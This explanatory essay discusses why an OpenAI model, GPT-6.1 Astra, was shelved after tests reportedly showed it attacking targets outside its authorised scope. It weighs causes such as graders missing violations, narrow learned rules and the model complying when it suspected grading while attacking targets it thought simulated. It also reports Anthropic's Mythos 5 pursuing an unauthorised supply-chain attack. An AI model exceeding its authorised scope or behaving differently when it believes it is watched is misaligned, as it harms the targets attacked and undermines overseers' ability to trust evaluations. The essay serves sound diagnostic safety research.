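OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In effect, OpenAI applied a scope constraint to the finished model. Withholding a model protects the public from its violations but does not change what the model has learned.

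### What could have caused the violations

None of these results shows that a task reward outweighed an alignment signal. For that to happen, Astra would have had to exceed its authorised scope during training, be penalised for it by OpenAI's graders, and still receive more reward than it would have for complying. OpenAI could check this in its training records by comparing the separate rewards for compliant and violating attempts at the same task. A stronger test would be to repeat Shen's experiment on a production model, retraining from the same starting model with a larger penalty and changing nothing else.

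If the graders missed the violations, a larger penalty would have little effect. The training records would contain high rewards and no penalties for attempts that had exceeded the authorised scope. Independent reviewers could look for this by rechecking a random sample of attempts that the graders had passed.

Astra may instead have learned too narrow a rule in training. It would then comply on tasks like those in training and fail on unfamiliar ones, and the graders would have had few violations to catch or miss. The contrast between the planted-target test and AISI's test fits this explanation, but the tests differ in too many ways to establish it. A better check would start with a training task that Astra handles well and gradually change who owns the forbidden target and how the instructions describe it.

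Astra could also have misunderstood its instructions. The large effect of one added sentence supports this explanation for many of the runs. But a misunderstanding doesn't explain the runs in which Astra attacked a target it had classified as out of scope. It also doesn't explain the four attacks that remained with the added sentence, unless Astra misread the clearer rule too.

If Astra believed the situation was simulated, that might explain both the good results and the bad ones. A model has a reason to comply if it suspects a grader is checking its conduct, but it may see no harm in attacking targets it thinks are fake. Souly and colleagues found that Astra commented on signs of simulation more often than the older models, and they think this may have caused some of its violations. But Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real. Souly and colleagues also point out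 that leaving the authorised scope disobeys the instructions whether or not the target is real. Researchers could test the effect of this belief by making the same scenarios more or less convincing.

Astra's greater skill may explain part of the gap between the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. This test measured ability, and the network was within the models' authorised scope.

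Suppose Astra and Sol had each started an out-of-scope attack in 40% of AISI's earlier runs. If Astra finished 73% of its attacks and Sol finished 16%, their completion rates would be about 29% and 6%, close to the real results, even though both models would be equally willing to attack. Researchers could separate willingness from skill by comparing how often each model decides to attack, or by giving both a forbidden action that is easy to carry out.

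OpenAI's mix of rewards is probably not the only one that can produce this behaviour. AISI has also investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during a routine test. The two developers may have made a similar mistake in their rewards, or both models may have learned to be persistent and stayed that way in situations that training didn't cover.
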